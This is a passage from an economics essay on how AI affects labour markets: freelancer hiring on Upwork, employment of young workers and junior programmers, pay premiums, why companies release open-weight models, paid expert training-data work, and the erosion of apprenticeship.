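The strong profiles also mostly belonged to people who were already busy, so the test may show that busy freelancers lost some of their lead, for whatever reason. According to Siddiq and Zhang, earlier research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in occupations exposed to the new AI tools lost jobs and earnings after the tools appeared, and that the top workers lost the most.

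Clients may also have stopped hiring anyone for some jobs. A company that translates its emails with ChatGPT doesn't need even a cheap translator. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) estimates that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar they had spent on labour with about three cents of AI spending. This is a fall in demand for workers, whereas interchangeability concerns how clients choose among the workers they still hire. The two could easily happen together if the jobs that disappeared were the ones for which clients used to seek out the best freelancers.

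### Who and what the Upwork data leave out

Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only as it stood in March 2026, so they used 2026 descriptions and prices to predict hiring in 2021. This time gap probably matters little for degrees and past jobs, and it seems tolerable for prices because freelancers with high posted rates in 2026 had generally earned high rates before ChatGPT too. A typical freelancer's actual rate varied by about $8 an hour over time, while posted rates varied by about $46 between freelancers. Descriptions and listed skills are easier to change, but the researchers reconstructed each person's ratings and feedback as they would have stood in each quarter.

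A bigger problem is that the data exclude freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026. If many of the weaker ones left, those who remained would look more alike. If many of the strong ones found better work elsewhere, the lead of strong profiles would shrink even if clients valued strong freelancers as much as before.

The estimate also leaves out anyone who joined after 2022. If AI lets people with little training compete for writing jobs, many of those people should be newcomers. They may have won some of the contracts that established freelancers lost, in which case the true shift towards less experienced people would be larger than estimated.

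The exposure scores also raise doubts because they are only 0.05 for software developers and 0 for graphic designers, although AI now writes a great deal of code and produces images. The results therefore mainly compare language work, such as translation, writing and editing, with all other work. If AI had made designers and programmers more interchangeable too, the comparison would understate AI's effect on writers.

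The results also don't show that pay fell. They are based on contract counts, which show whom clients hire. Each posted rate comes from a single date, so the data can't show whether freelancers cut their prices. Writers who lose work to cheaper competitors may well have to cut theirs eventually.

### When everyone can write a good application

AI may also have made freelancers harder to tell apart without making their work more alike. A careful, well-written application used to be a fairly good sign of a careful worker because writing one took time and some skill, but almost anyone can now produce one in a minute with AI.

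Siddiq and Zhang cite several studies of this effect. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright found that AI can make good candidates harder to pick out, because it improves cover letters and narrows the visible difference between experts and other people. Galdin and Silbert found that customising a letter gives an applicant less of an advantage now that AI makes it easy. Cui, Dias and Ye studied an AI tool for writing cover letters in an online labour market and found that the letters fitted the jobs better, but that a good fit became less closely linked to getting a callback.

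AI-assisted writing isn't always bad for employers. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton found that help with writing résumés led to more hiring, perhaps because clearer résumés made good candidates easier to recognise. But if clients do learn less from applications, they have a reason to rely more on price, since someone who can't tell which of ten translators is best may as well choose a cheap one.

Both explanations predict much of what happened on Upwork, but they differ on what the client gets. If AI has made translators' work more similar, a cheap translator's version should be nearly as good as a more expensive one's. If it has only made their applications more similar, clients who choose by price should end up with worse translations more often. In that case, good translators would still be scarce, and clients would benefit from a better way to find them, such as a paid trial.

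Siddiq and Zhang argue that weaker applications can't be the whole explanation, because education, job history and reputation also lost importance, and these are harder to improve with AI than a description of oneself. This is reasonable, but the fall in demand for whole fields could also have made all of these matter less to a similar degree, and freelancers write the descriptions of their own past jobs and portfolios, which AI could improve too. Siddiq and Zhang also couldn't see cover letters, where AI may have changed applications most. Comparing clients' ratings of cheap and expensive freelancers after each job would be a better test of whether the work itself had become more alike.

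### Why young people are losing ground

Employers of permanent staff can judge applicants on more than a cover letter, and they can redesign a job before filling it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three-fifths rose by about 10%.

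For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. If those jobs had kept pace, there would have been 110, so the shortfall is 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

Firms created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave, as did those in other jobs. The decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where, according to records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, people mostly have AI do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

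Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and don't claim to have shown that AI caused them. *Looking for the Ladder*, from the American think tank EIG, responded to an earlier version of their paper by arguing that the timing made AI an implausible cause. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, and few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within six months. This is a good objection to blaming AI for the early decline, but it is less persuasive for the following three years, when the gap kept growing.

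The pandemic probably explains some of the fall in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment in these occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. But that entire gain had disappeared by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points of the fall came afterwards.

Education is harder to rule out. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35% graduates, so anything that made graduates less attractive to employers could look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18% to 9%. But 9% may understate AI's effect, because AI may affect graduates by supplying the knowledge that universities teach.

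The gap also looks much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind by about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large government survey, a difference small enough that it could be chance. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Large firms and exposed jobs also make up a larger share of the ADP sample than of the country as a whole. The main monthly survey includes too few young people in each occupation to settle the matter.

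Other studies conflict too. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that in some research the apparent effect of AI weakens considerably after accounting for remote work, which may make firms reluctant to hire people who need supervision. It also cites a study of 110 economies in which job adverts in exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones. The Dallas Fed calculates that even if every missing young worker had become unemployed, the American unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

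Firms may also be cutting back on work that AI can't do. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) finds that firms more exposed to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, increased their job postings more slowly in all five broad groups of occupations. The estimates were largest for sales and office jobs but negative even for construction and maintenance. AI agents can't do much of a plumber's work, so some of these firms may have been saving money generally or growing more slowly for other reasons.

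### Copilot and the junior programmer

Programmers are the best-studied case because researchers can see which firms bought GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions about it. Studies of these firms have reached opposite conclusions. Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, found that firms with Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because they hired more beginners. The new hires listed about 5% more skills outside programming, and no fewer coding skills.

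Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found the reverse for AI in general. Among 285,000 American firms, they counted as adopters those that had advertised for people to bring AI into the business. Junior employment at adopters then fell sharply compared with other firms, mostly because adopters hired more slowly, while senior employment hardly changed.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) shows why simple comparisons can mislead. Firms that later bought Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed down sharply in 2022, before large firms could buy it. Relative to firms that never bought it, their hiring fell by about 10% after ChatGPT's release, but their technical workforce was nearly 7% larger. A researcher could conclude that AI destroyed or created jobs, depending on whether they counted hires or staff, but both results may only reflect the earlier boom.

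Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using the dates of routine contract reviews. Large firms have to put new software through legal, security and budget checks, which is easier when the relevant people are already meeting to review an existing contract. All 5,414 firms in the study already used GitHub to store their code, and their review dates were set before Copilot went on sale to large firms in January 2023. A firm with a review in February therefore tended to buy Copilot sooner than a firm with one in October, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

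A year after a review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical staff each month. If Copilot caused the whole difference in hiring, then hiring must have been about a third lower at the roughly one in five firms that bought Copilot because of the review. Raymond and Dillon's preferred calculation, which uses quarterly data, puts the fall at 29%, but the plausible range runs from a fall of about 60% to a rise of 9%.

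The results by type of job are clearer. Firms that bought Copilot because of a review hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers. They hired about as many experienced software engineers as before, and their hiring of systems and network engineers did not fall. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical staff went into coding-heavy jobs, and the estimates imply that this share fell to 52%. An annual budget cut is unlikely to explain these results, because reviews had no such effect before Copilot existed and did not affect the hiring of accountants.

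This answer seems more reliable, although it applies to large firms that a meeting could persuade to buy Copilot, and keener buyers may have reacted differently. Commercial interest doesn't explain the disagreement with Baird and colleagues, because both sides have ties to Microsoft. Dillon works there, and Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills* notes that Baird and colleagues work at LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

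Copilot also explains only part of the slump in programming jobs. Technical hiring at the firms in the study fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, and Copilot accounts for between 10% and 51% of that fall, depending on how widely the estimated effect applies. The rest may reflect higher interest rates, overhiring during the pandemic or tax changes. The data end in June 2025, before large companies could buy business versions of coding agents such as Claude Code, so the effect may have grown since.

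### Are programmers now easier to replace?

Raymond and Dillon did not find that employers had become less choosy, as they should have if AI had made programmers interchangeable. In Fukui and colleagues' model, a firm that standardises a job accepts more of its applicants and fills the vacancy sooner. But technical vacancies stayed open for about as long as before, although there were fewer of them. Newly hired experienced software engineers had about 1.3 more years of experience than those hired before, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. The junior engineers whom firms still hired had much the same qualifications as their predecessors.

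Firms seem to need fewer beginners and to care more about who fills the senior jobs. This fits the case in Autor and Thompson's framework where a machine takes over the easier tasks. A junior engineer often writes code that someone else has specified and will check. An experienced engineer also designs the system and is responsible if it fails. With Copilot, the experienced engineer may write the code instead of passing it to a junior.

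A tool can double a beginner's output and still reduce demand for beginners if it lets senior colleagues do without them. AI may therefore not open a profession to weaker workers even if it helps them most, and the evidence on Copilot doesn't suggest that it will.

Beginners could still be interchangeable with one another. If several new graduates can produce similar code with the same tool, an employer might choose among them almost at random. It would then have little reason to keep paying them well, so pay would be a better measure of this effect than the number of jobs.

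### What pay shows

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that basic pay followed much the same trend in jobs more and less exposed to AI, at every age. Averages could hide a fall in pay, because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with better-paid staff. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in more exposed jobs, whatever their age. Young recruits' starting pay had no obvious connection with exposure.

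The records leave out bonuses and shares, which are large in many jobs exposed to AI, and employers are often slow to change salaries. AI may also be taking over the hard tasks in some occupations and the easy ones in others, with opposite effects on pay that cancel out. Still, a large influx of newcomers or a sharp loss of bargaining power should have affected starting pay by mid-2026, and the records show no such effect.

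Changes in relative pay are easier to detect. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to generative AI with the quarter least exposed, using a national survey of American workers' earnings from 2018 to June 2026. Before ChatGPT's release, each extra year of education was associated with about 7.5% higher pay in the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, this premium fell by about half a percentage point relative to the least exposed occupations.

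The premium for another year of experience rose by about a quarter of a percentage point for workers three years into their careers. The change was too small to detect at fifteen years, and at twenty-five the premium fell slightly. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found no similar changes at the start of the pandemic, and their results held when they allowed the earlier premiums for education and experience to differ by occupation.

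They explain this with a distinction that Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use, between knowledge that people can write down and teach and judgement that they learn through practice. AI supplies a lot of the teachable knowledge, which makes a long education less of an advantage. Judgement becomes more valuable because someone has to know which of the AI's answers to trust. AI may also make some late-career workers' experience obsolete, where it concerns older ways of working.

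On this evidence, two colleagues who differ only in education have become slightly closer substitutes, while a beginner and someone with five years' practice have become less close ones. This agrees with Raymond and Dillon's findings on the hiring of programmers. It would also help explain why new graduates are struggling, since their education has lost some of its value and they don't yet have the practice employers want.

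The changes are small, however. For two people whose education differs by four years, the fall in the premium reduces the pay gap by only about two percentage points. The survey also covers different people before and after ChatGPT, so if firms now choose beginners more carefully, the experience premium could change even if the value of an individual's experience stayed the same.

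## Do AI companies gain from cheap expertise, or do their customers?

The saving from cheap expertise goes mostly to whoever supplies a part of the service that few others can supply. If AI companies compete closely, the saving goes to their customers or to any experts whose skill is still scarce. In late 2026, customers can choose among many similar models for ordinary office work but only a few for long, difficult tasks. Most of those models run on chips from a handful of companies.

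### Which layers each company wants cheap

Suppose a business uses AI to draft its contracts. The work runs on chips in a cloud company's data centre. A model writes the text, and an application gives the model the business's documents and displays the result. A lawyer decides what the contract has to achieve and checks the draft. The chipmaker, the cloud company, the model developer, the application developer and the lawyer share what the business pays, and each would like the others to charge less.

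| Layer | Typical seller | What the seller wants cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Models and applications |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft | Chips and models |
| Model | OpenAI, Anthropic | Chips, cloud computing and the checking of its output |
| Application | Makers of legal or coding tools | Models and checking |
| Specifying and checking | Lawyers, programmers | Everything except their own skill |

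Some companies sell several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing and trains models. Companies also work to make one another replaceable. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so none of the three can easily overcharge it. Application makers do the same to model companies by sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it.

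The island example shows why a chip maker might fund free models. The hotel's profit rose from 900 to 2,025 once rival boats had brought the fare down to cost, and a chip maker would gain in the same way if the model became free. On those figures, the chip maker could profitably give away its own model if it cost less than 1,125 to develop.

### Why companies give models away

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, subject to its licence. In August 2026 Nvidia offered a small open-weight model that companies could use and change without paying. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that free AI means more demand for chips, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). Huang stated the strategy as clearly as Gates's memo about Netscape did, but he was describing his own company's plans rather than a rival's.

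Free models might also give Nvidia more customers. *英伟达开源战略升级*, an analysis by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that three direct customers provided 54% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 26 April, although some of them may have been manufacturers or distributors. If a few AI companies did most of the world's computing, they could bargain hard or move their steadier work to their own chips. 鲍 argues that Nvidia would be safer if thousands of businesses ran different models, because no single specialised chip could handle them all. *Laws of Tech* compares a company in this position to an arms dealer, who would much prefer three customers to two, because two can still cooperate.

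The free models have to be good, because a bank won't buy chips to run a model that it can't trust with serious work. Liang (2026) reports in *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* that Nvidia spent $6 billion to license technology from the AI company Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers. When Nvidia announced more models in December, it said that they would advance American leadership in technology. It also urged customers to "own your own intelligence" (Martindale, 2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*), which they will need chips to do.

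Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Amazon (2026) said that customers wanted control over their AI, including the freedom to run it on their own hardware. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) says they had also asked for an open-weight model from an American company. These reasons are plausible, but Amazon has kept some advantages for its cloud business. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) says that Ergo's fastest version runs on Amazon's own chips and produces 2,200 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard version. A report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) says it was unclear how easily customers could run Ergo elsewhere at first.

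Ergo's licence lets anyone build the model into a product for free, but a company that sells hosted access to it needs a separate agreement if its group's annual revenue is above $20 million, according to KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*. Customers don't need that rule to control their own AI. The licence makes the model cheap for users while making it harder for rival clouds to profit from it.

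Meta's motives have become less clear. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it could give models away and benefit if other people improved them. But Meta now offers developers access to its models through its own service. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the release will bring the benefits of AI to everyone and help safety research. The licence lets "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some must pay. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta is also keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Meta may therefore have released Muse Spark Open partly to attract paying customers.

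A company can also stop giving things away once it has benefited from doing so. *Laws of Tech* recounts how the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons let competitors use the game's core rules in 2000, hoping to sell more of its own rulebook. In 2022, when the game was thriving, the publisher tried to impose a stricter licence, and backed down only after other publishers threatened to leave. An AI company can't take back a model that people have downloaded, but it can refuse to release the next one.

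Chinese companies make it harder for anyone to charge much for an average model. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat Ergo on eight of nine public tests. Alibaba has released many open models and, like Amazon, sells cloud computing, so it can profit from free models. Moonshot mainly sells access to its models, so its reasons for releasing open weights are less obvious. It may be trying to win foreign customers who wouldn't send their data to a Chinese company but would run a Chinese model themselves.

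### Stability AI gives away its product

Stability AI, a London start-up, had no second product to profit from. In August 2022 it released Stable Diffusion, which made pictures from written descriptions and was small enough to run on a home computer. People built many applications with it, and hosting companies and application makers could sell its pictures without paying Stability anything. Stability raised about $100 million that autumn, but by early 2024 it was reportedly losing several times what it earned. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March, and new investors rescued it in June.

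Stability had made image models cheap, which helped sellers of chips, computing and design software, but the image model was the product Stability itself needed to sell. Spolsky feared that Java would cause Sun the same problem by making its computers interchangeable with others. The free model is probably only part of the reason for Stability's losses, since poor management and high computing costs may also have contributed. Stability later began charging businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue for commercial use of its newer models.

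### How AI companies buy expertise

AI companies also buy knowledge from the people whose work they want models to do. Models became good at programming partly because a computer can check whether code runs. A model can try many solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. No automatic test exists for whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies pay professionals to write the test.

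凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes how this works. Katya (not her real name) had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of the work. An AI interviewer assessed her for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data. She then joined several hundred people who wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with an ideal answer to each and detailed criteria for judging other answers. A task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya which AI company the work was for.

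Some experts are offered high hourly pay. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of $400 for civil rights lawyers, $170 for some physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Katya had answered a copywriting advertisement with rates starting at $45. Annual earnings are also hard to estimate from hourly rates, because projects can end abruptly. Katya's stopped two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat.

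Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. In July it was trying to raise $500 million at a $20 billion valuation, according to *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (Nieva, 2026). But in November *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) called it a $10 billion company that had recently raised $250 million, so investors may have been less keen than Mercor had hoped. Its competitors include Surge AI and Scale AI, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, which are large enough to bargain over the price.

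The people doing the work may have less bargaining power. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), they include professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work and recent graduates with advanced degrees, as well as people with full-time jobs who want extra income. Many therefore have few good alternatives to this work. In 2025 workers sued Surge AI in California, arguing that it had wrongly classed them as contractors and so denied them employee pay and benefits.

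Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that public tests of AI agents so far cover only 208 of 923 American occupations, even when five test questions are enough to count an occupation as covered. They cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 kinds of healthcare practitioner. Mercor sells such tests, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps. The map also leaves out AI companies' private tests.

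### A complement or a substitute?

An expert's work can either complement an AI model or substitute for it. If a client always has a lawyer check AI drafts, lower legal fees make the whole service cheaper, so the AI company sells more. But lower fees take business away from the AI company when clients are choosing between AI and a lawyer.

In the second case, the AI company is better off if lawyers stay expensive. If lawyers charge 40 for a contract, the company can charge almost 40 to produce one without them, but if plenty of good lawyers would do the job for 10, it can't charge more than 10. Commoditising legal work would therefore hurt the AI company, as cheap high-speed trains would hurt an airline.

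An AI company that pays lawyers for tasks, answers and criteria is mainly building a substitute for them. It buys some of their time so that it can later sell the same kind of work without them. It doesn't need lawyers in general to become cheap, and hiring them slightly raises demand for their time.

But the criteria can also make the complement cheaper. If a model can check most of its own draft, the client may need only fifteen minutes of a lawyer's time instead of an hour. Or a paralegal may be able to do the checking, as with the simpler tool that let anyone do a skilled worker's job. An AI company would gain from that, so it can have good reasons to want the lawyers who check its model's work to be cheap and the lawyers who compete with the model to be expensive.

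Buying expertise for an AI model differs from training an apprentice because a model can be copied. A lawyer who trains an apprentice creates one new competitor, whereas an improvement based on a lawyer's work can go into every copy of the model. If an AI company pays a lawyer $400 an hour to spend five hours on a set of criteria, the work costs $2,000, or a fifth of a cent per contract if the model is used on a million contracts.

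*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) builds a model around the difference between skilled people, whose number is limited, and AI agents, which can be copied. In its example, six coders could each earn 0.25 outside the industry, but each earns 1.49 in it because customers want much more software than the six can write. The extra pay is rent that comes from the limited number of coders, and copying removes that limit. A copy of an AI agent costs 1 in computing, so if a copy could do everything a coder does, no firm would pay a coder more than 1, however much demand grew.

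But a team can still outperform an AI system that is better than the average person. When six writers join the six coders, everyone's pay rises to 4.13 because each group is good at what the other does badly. Two coordinators, who are poor at both coding and writing, earn 2.41 because they help larger teams work together. Imas and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on pay depends partly on how firms reorganise. AI might make a person more valuable in their present team, then lead the firm to adopt a structure in which it needs fewer people like them. The paper's examples are invented scenarios of what could happen, not forecasts.

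### Who keeps the saving

The earlier example of a toolmaker and a skilled worker shows how much the answer depends on competition. The worker could earn 10 elsewhere, the tool costs nothing to supply, and the number of jobs customers buy is 100 minus the total price.

| | Tool's price | Worker's fee | Jobs | Toolmaker's profit | Workers' gain over other work | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
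| One toolmaker, scarce skill | 30 | 40 | 30 | 900 | 900 | 450 |
| One toolmaker, anyone can do the job | 45 | 10 | 45 | 2,025 | 0 | 1,012.50 |
| Rival toolmakers, scarce skill | 0 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 2,025 | 1,012.50 |
| Rival toolmakers, anyone can do the job | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 4,050 |

If competition pushes the tool's price to 0 while the skill stays scarce, the worker's fee rises from 40 to 55, a gain equal to what the toolmaker would have made by opening up the job. If both the tool and the skill are plentiful, a job costs 10 and customers keep the whole gain, which is four times as large as when only one of them is plentiful. So if an AI company makes expertise cheap but fails to stay ahead of its competitors, most of the benefit will go to its customers.

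Amazon's comparison of models suggests that competition is strong for some kinds of work and weak for others. On a public test of professional tasks, six open-weight models scored between 86 and 89, and the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 90.8. Customers with such work could reasonably choose by price. On Amazon's own test of very long programming tasks, the best open-weight model scored 20.5 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 72.6. The few companies whose models can do this work should be able to charge well above cost, at least until others catch up.

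A free model also doesn't make the tool free, since someone has to pay for the chips and electricity to run it. If only one company could supply the chips, that company would take the toolmaker's place in the table.

The customers of AI companies are often businesses with customers of their own, and they may keep part of the saving too. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, used job adverts that asked for AI skills to estimate how quickly American industries were adopting AI. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest listed company's share of industry sales rose about 8 percentage points more in industries where such adverts grew one standard deviation faster. That link disappeared between 2019 and 2025, but the ratio of sales to direct production costs still rose about 4% more in such industries, which suggests that companies kept some of what AI saved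 them.

In their model, this happens because adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms do it first and take sales from small ones. Once about 15% of firms use AI, further adoption mostly helps smaller firms catch up. About 18% of US firms now use it, so large firms' lead should shrink. But if adoption spreads because AI gets cheaper, margins keep rising, since firms lower their prices by less than their costs fall. The data show only that AI adoption and margins grew together, and profitable industries may have had more money to spend on AI staff.

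### What a single AI supplier could do

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) show that if one company controls AI, workers may suffer a "double harm", first when cheap AI replaces them and again when its price goes up. In Jackson and Kanik's model, by contrast, a high price for AI protects the workers it could replace.

Suppose an employer pays clerks 40 a job, and competing AI suppliers offer to do the work for 5. The clerks lose their jobs and crowd into other work, where pay falls to 20, though cheaper goods make up for part of their loss. Then one AI company drives out the others and raises its price to 19. A clerk would still cost 20, so the employer keeps using AI and none of the jobs come back. But the employer's higher costs have raised its prices, so the clerks now pay more for what they buy.

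The clerks' low pay also limits what the AI company can charge, because employers would start hiring people again if the price rose above 20. The company can partly get around this limit by charging businesses a fixed fee for access as well as a price per use. The fixed fee doesn't affect the cost of an extra job, but it means fewer businesses can afford to operate, so customers have less choice.

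Athey and Scott Morton assume that a country imports its AI, so the supplier's profits go abroad. This assumption fits most countries better than it fits the United States, where some of the profit returns as wages, taxes and dividends. The result also depends on AI replacing a group of workers completely.

### Could small firms pay experts more?

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect experts to do well in small firms that coordinate many specialised AI agents. Connecting every pair among 20 suppliers would take 190 links, but if they all follow one standard, each needs only one link to it. A small firm could then buy in most of what it needs, and the agents' makers would have to compete because customers could easily switch.

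Such a firm might earn a great deal per employee. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014. Klein and Wieczorek argue that such firms would also pay well, because losing one engineer out of ten can be a disaster, while losing one out of ten thousand hardly matters.

They add that the small firm can pay more only if it keeps the surplus, which a platform or model company might take by charging more. In the table, this is the difference between a fee of 55 and a fee of 40. They run a company that builds software for such firms, and they haven't yet tested their predictions on a large sample. Cheaper coordination could equally help large companies manage more people, and they accept that this is likely in industries where knowledge changes slowly.

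Even if the small firm keeps the surplus, its owners have little reason to share it with a worker who checks routine output, because they could replace that worker within days.

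## What limits the strategy, and what can workers and governments do?

Firms that make their workers cheap and replaceable may later run short of experts, because people usually learn difficult work by doing easier work first. A single firm often has little reason to prevent this shortage if competitors can hire the people it trains. Workers can protect the price of a skill through licences, union contracts or control over their own data, but customers and people outside the trade usually bear part of the cost. If governments can identify tools that make skill more valuable, they could encourage them.

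### Turnover and lost learning

Easily replaced staff may quit more often, and Kim suggests checking whether firms with more standardised jobs have higher turnover. In many simple jobs, higher turnover would cost the firm little. At Fukui and colleagues' estimate of $71 a hire, a restaurant could replace a cook several times a year for a few hundred dollars.

Lost learning is a bigger problem in the professions. Farrell and Katz showed that suppliers stop paying for research if another firm will take the gains, and workers have a similar reason not to study a skill that will soon be cheap. They may also get less practice. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that scientists, doctors and judges develop judgement through "productive struggle" with problems early in their careers. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues,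 2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people randomly assigned to use AI learned less from their work.

### How juniors pay for their training

Most trainees can't afford to pay an expert to teach them, and an expert has no good way to enforce a promise to pay later. Instead, trainees do useful work for lower pay in return for learning the job. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, according to *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano on Silicon Continent. If AI reviews the contracts, the junior lawyer has less to offer in return for training.

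Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when the bargain survives. In a simplified version of their model, a fully trained worker produces *F* a year, and a trainee works unpaid but can leave at any time and earn whatever they can already produce. The firm teaches slowly so that the trainee always has enough left to learn to make staying worthwhile. To keep them there, the trainee's output has to grow at the interest rate, *r*.

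The firm discounts future income at the same rate, so each year of training is worth as much to it as the first. Its gain is the trainee's starting output multiplied by the years of training, *T*:

firm's gain = *T* × *F* × *e*⁻ʳᵀ

Longer training gives the firm more years of work, but the trainee starts out less productive. The gain is highest when *T* is 1/*r*, which is ten years at an interest rate of 10%. The trainee then starts at *F*/*e*, or about 37% of full output (*e* is about 2.718).

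AI changes this because a trainee is useful only once they can produce more than AI does alone. If that level is above *F*/*e*, the firm has to teach more at the start and has less knowledge left to trade for the trainee's work.

| | AI's output alone | Fully trained worker's output | Years of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 100 | 10 | 368 |
| AI does the basic work | 50 | 100 | 6.9 | 347 |
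| AI does most of the work | 80 | 100 | 2.2 | 179 |
| AI does most of the work and helps experts | 80 | 240 | 10 | 883 |

If recruiting and teaching a trainee cost 200, the firm would stop hiring trainees only in the third case. Garicano and Rayo prove that training is at least as profitable as before AI whenever a trained worker produces more than *e* times as much as a novice who can only just outperform AI. Below that ratio, further progress in AI could end the career path.

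In Martinez (2026), *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, Rayo describes a race between a rising floor, which is what AI produces alone, and a rising ceiling, which is what the best-trained people produce using AI. A firm would have to compare the two in its own work to find out which is rising faster.

### When one firm trains and when it waits

A firm that recovers its costs during training doesn't mind much if the trainee then leaves. Once juniors' work no longer covers the cost of training them, the firm has to recover that cost afterwards, when a competitor that spent nothing on training can offer the new expert more money. Garicano calls this the "AI-Becker problem", after the economist Gary Becker, who explained why firms are reluctant to teach skills that are useful to other employers.

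Trainees could keep firms from automating too much junior work by accepting very low pay, but they need enough to live on. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models this limit and finds that firms then automate too much.

Afrouzi and colleagues add that one junior's pay cut is too small to change how a firm organises work for hundreds of people. In their model, if people can learn a great deal on the job, the same cheap technology can lead to two outcomes. Either managers use it to create new kinds of work from which beginners learn, or firms automate so many tasks that beginners learn little and good managers become scarce. Firms' profits are about the same either way, so workers bear almost all the loss from the second outcome.

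A firm has more reason to train if its own methods take a long time to learn or experienced outsiders are expensive. IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. IBM quotes its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, as saying that without such hiring "the well simply dries up" within three to five years. According to Fortune (2026), she also argued that poaching would probably cost more and that outsiders take longer to adapt. The same article cites a survey in which 37% of organisations planned to replace early-career roles with AI. If most of them do, experienced people should become more expensive and training more attractive, but new experts would take years to train.

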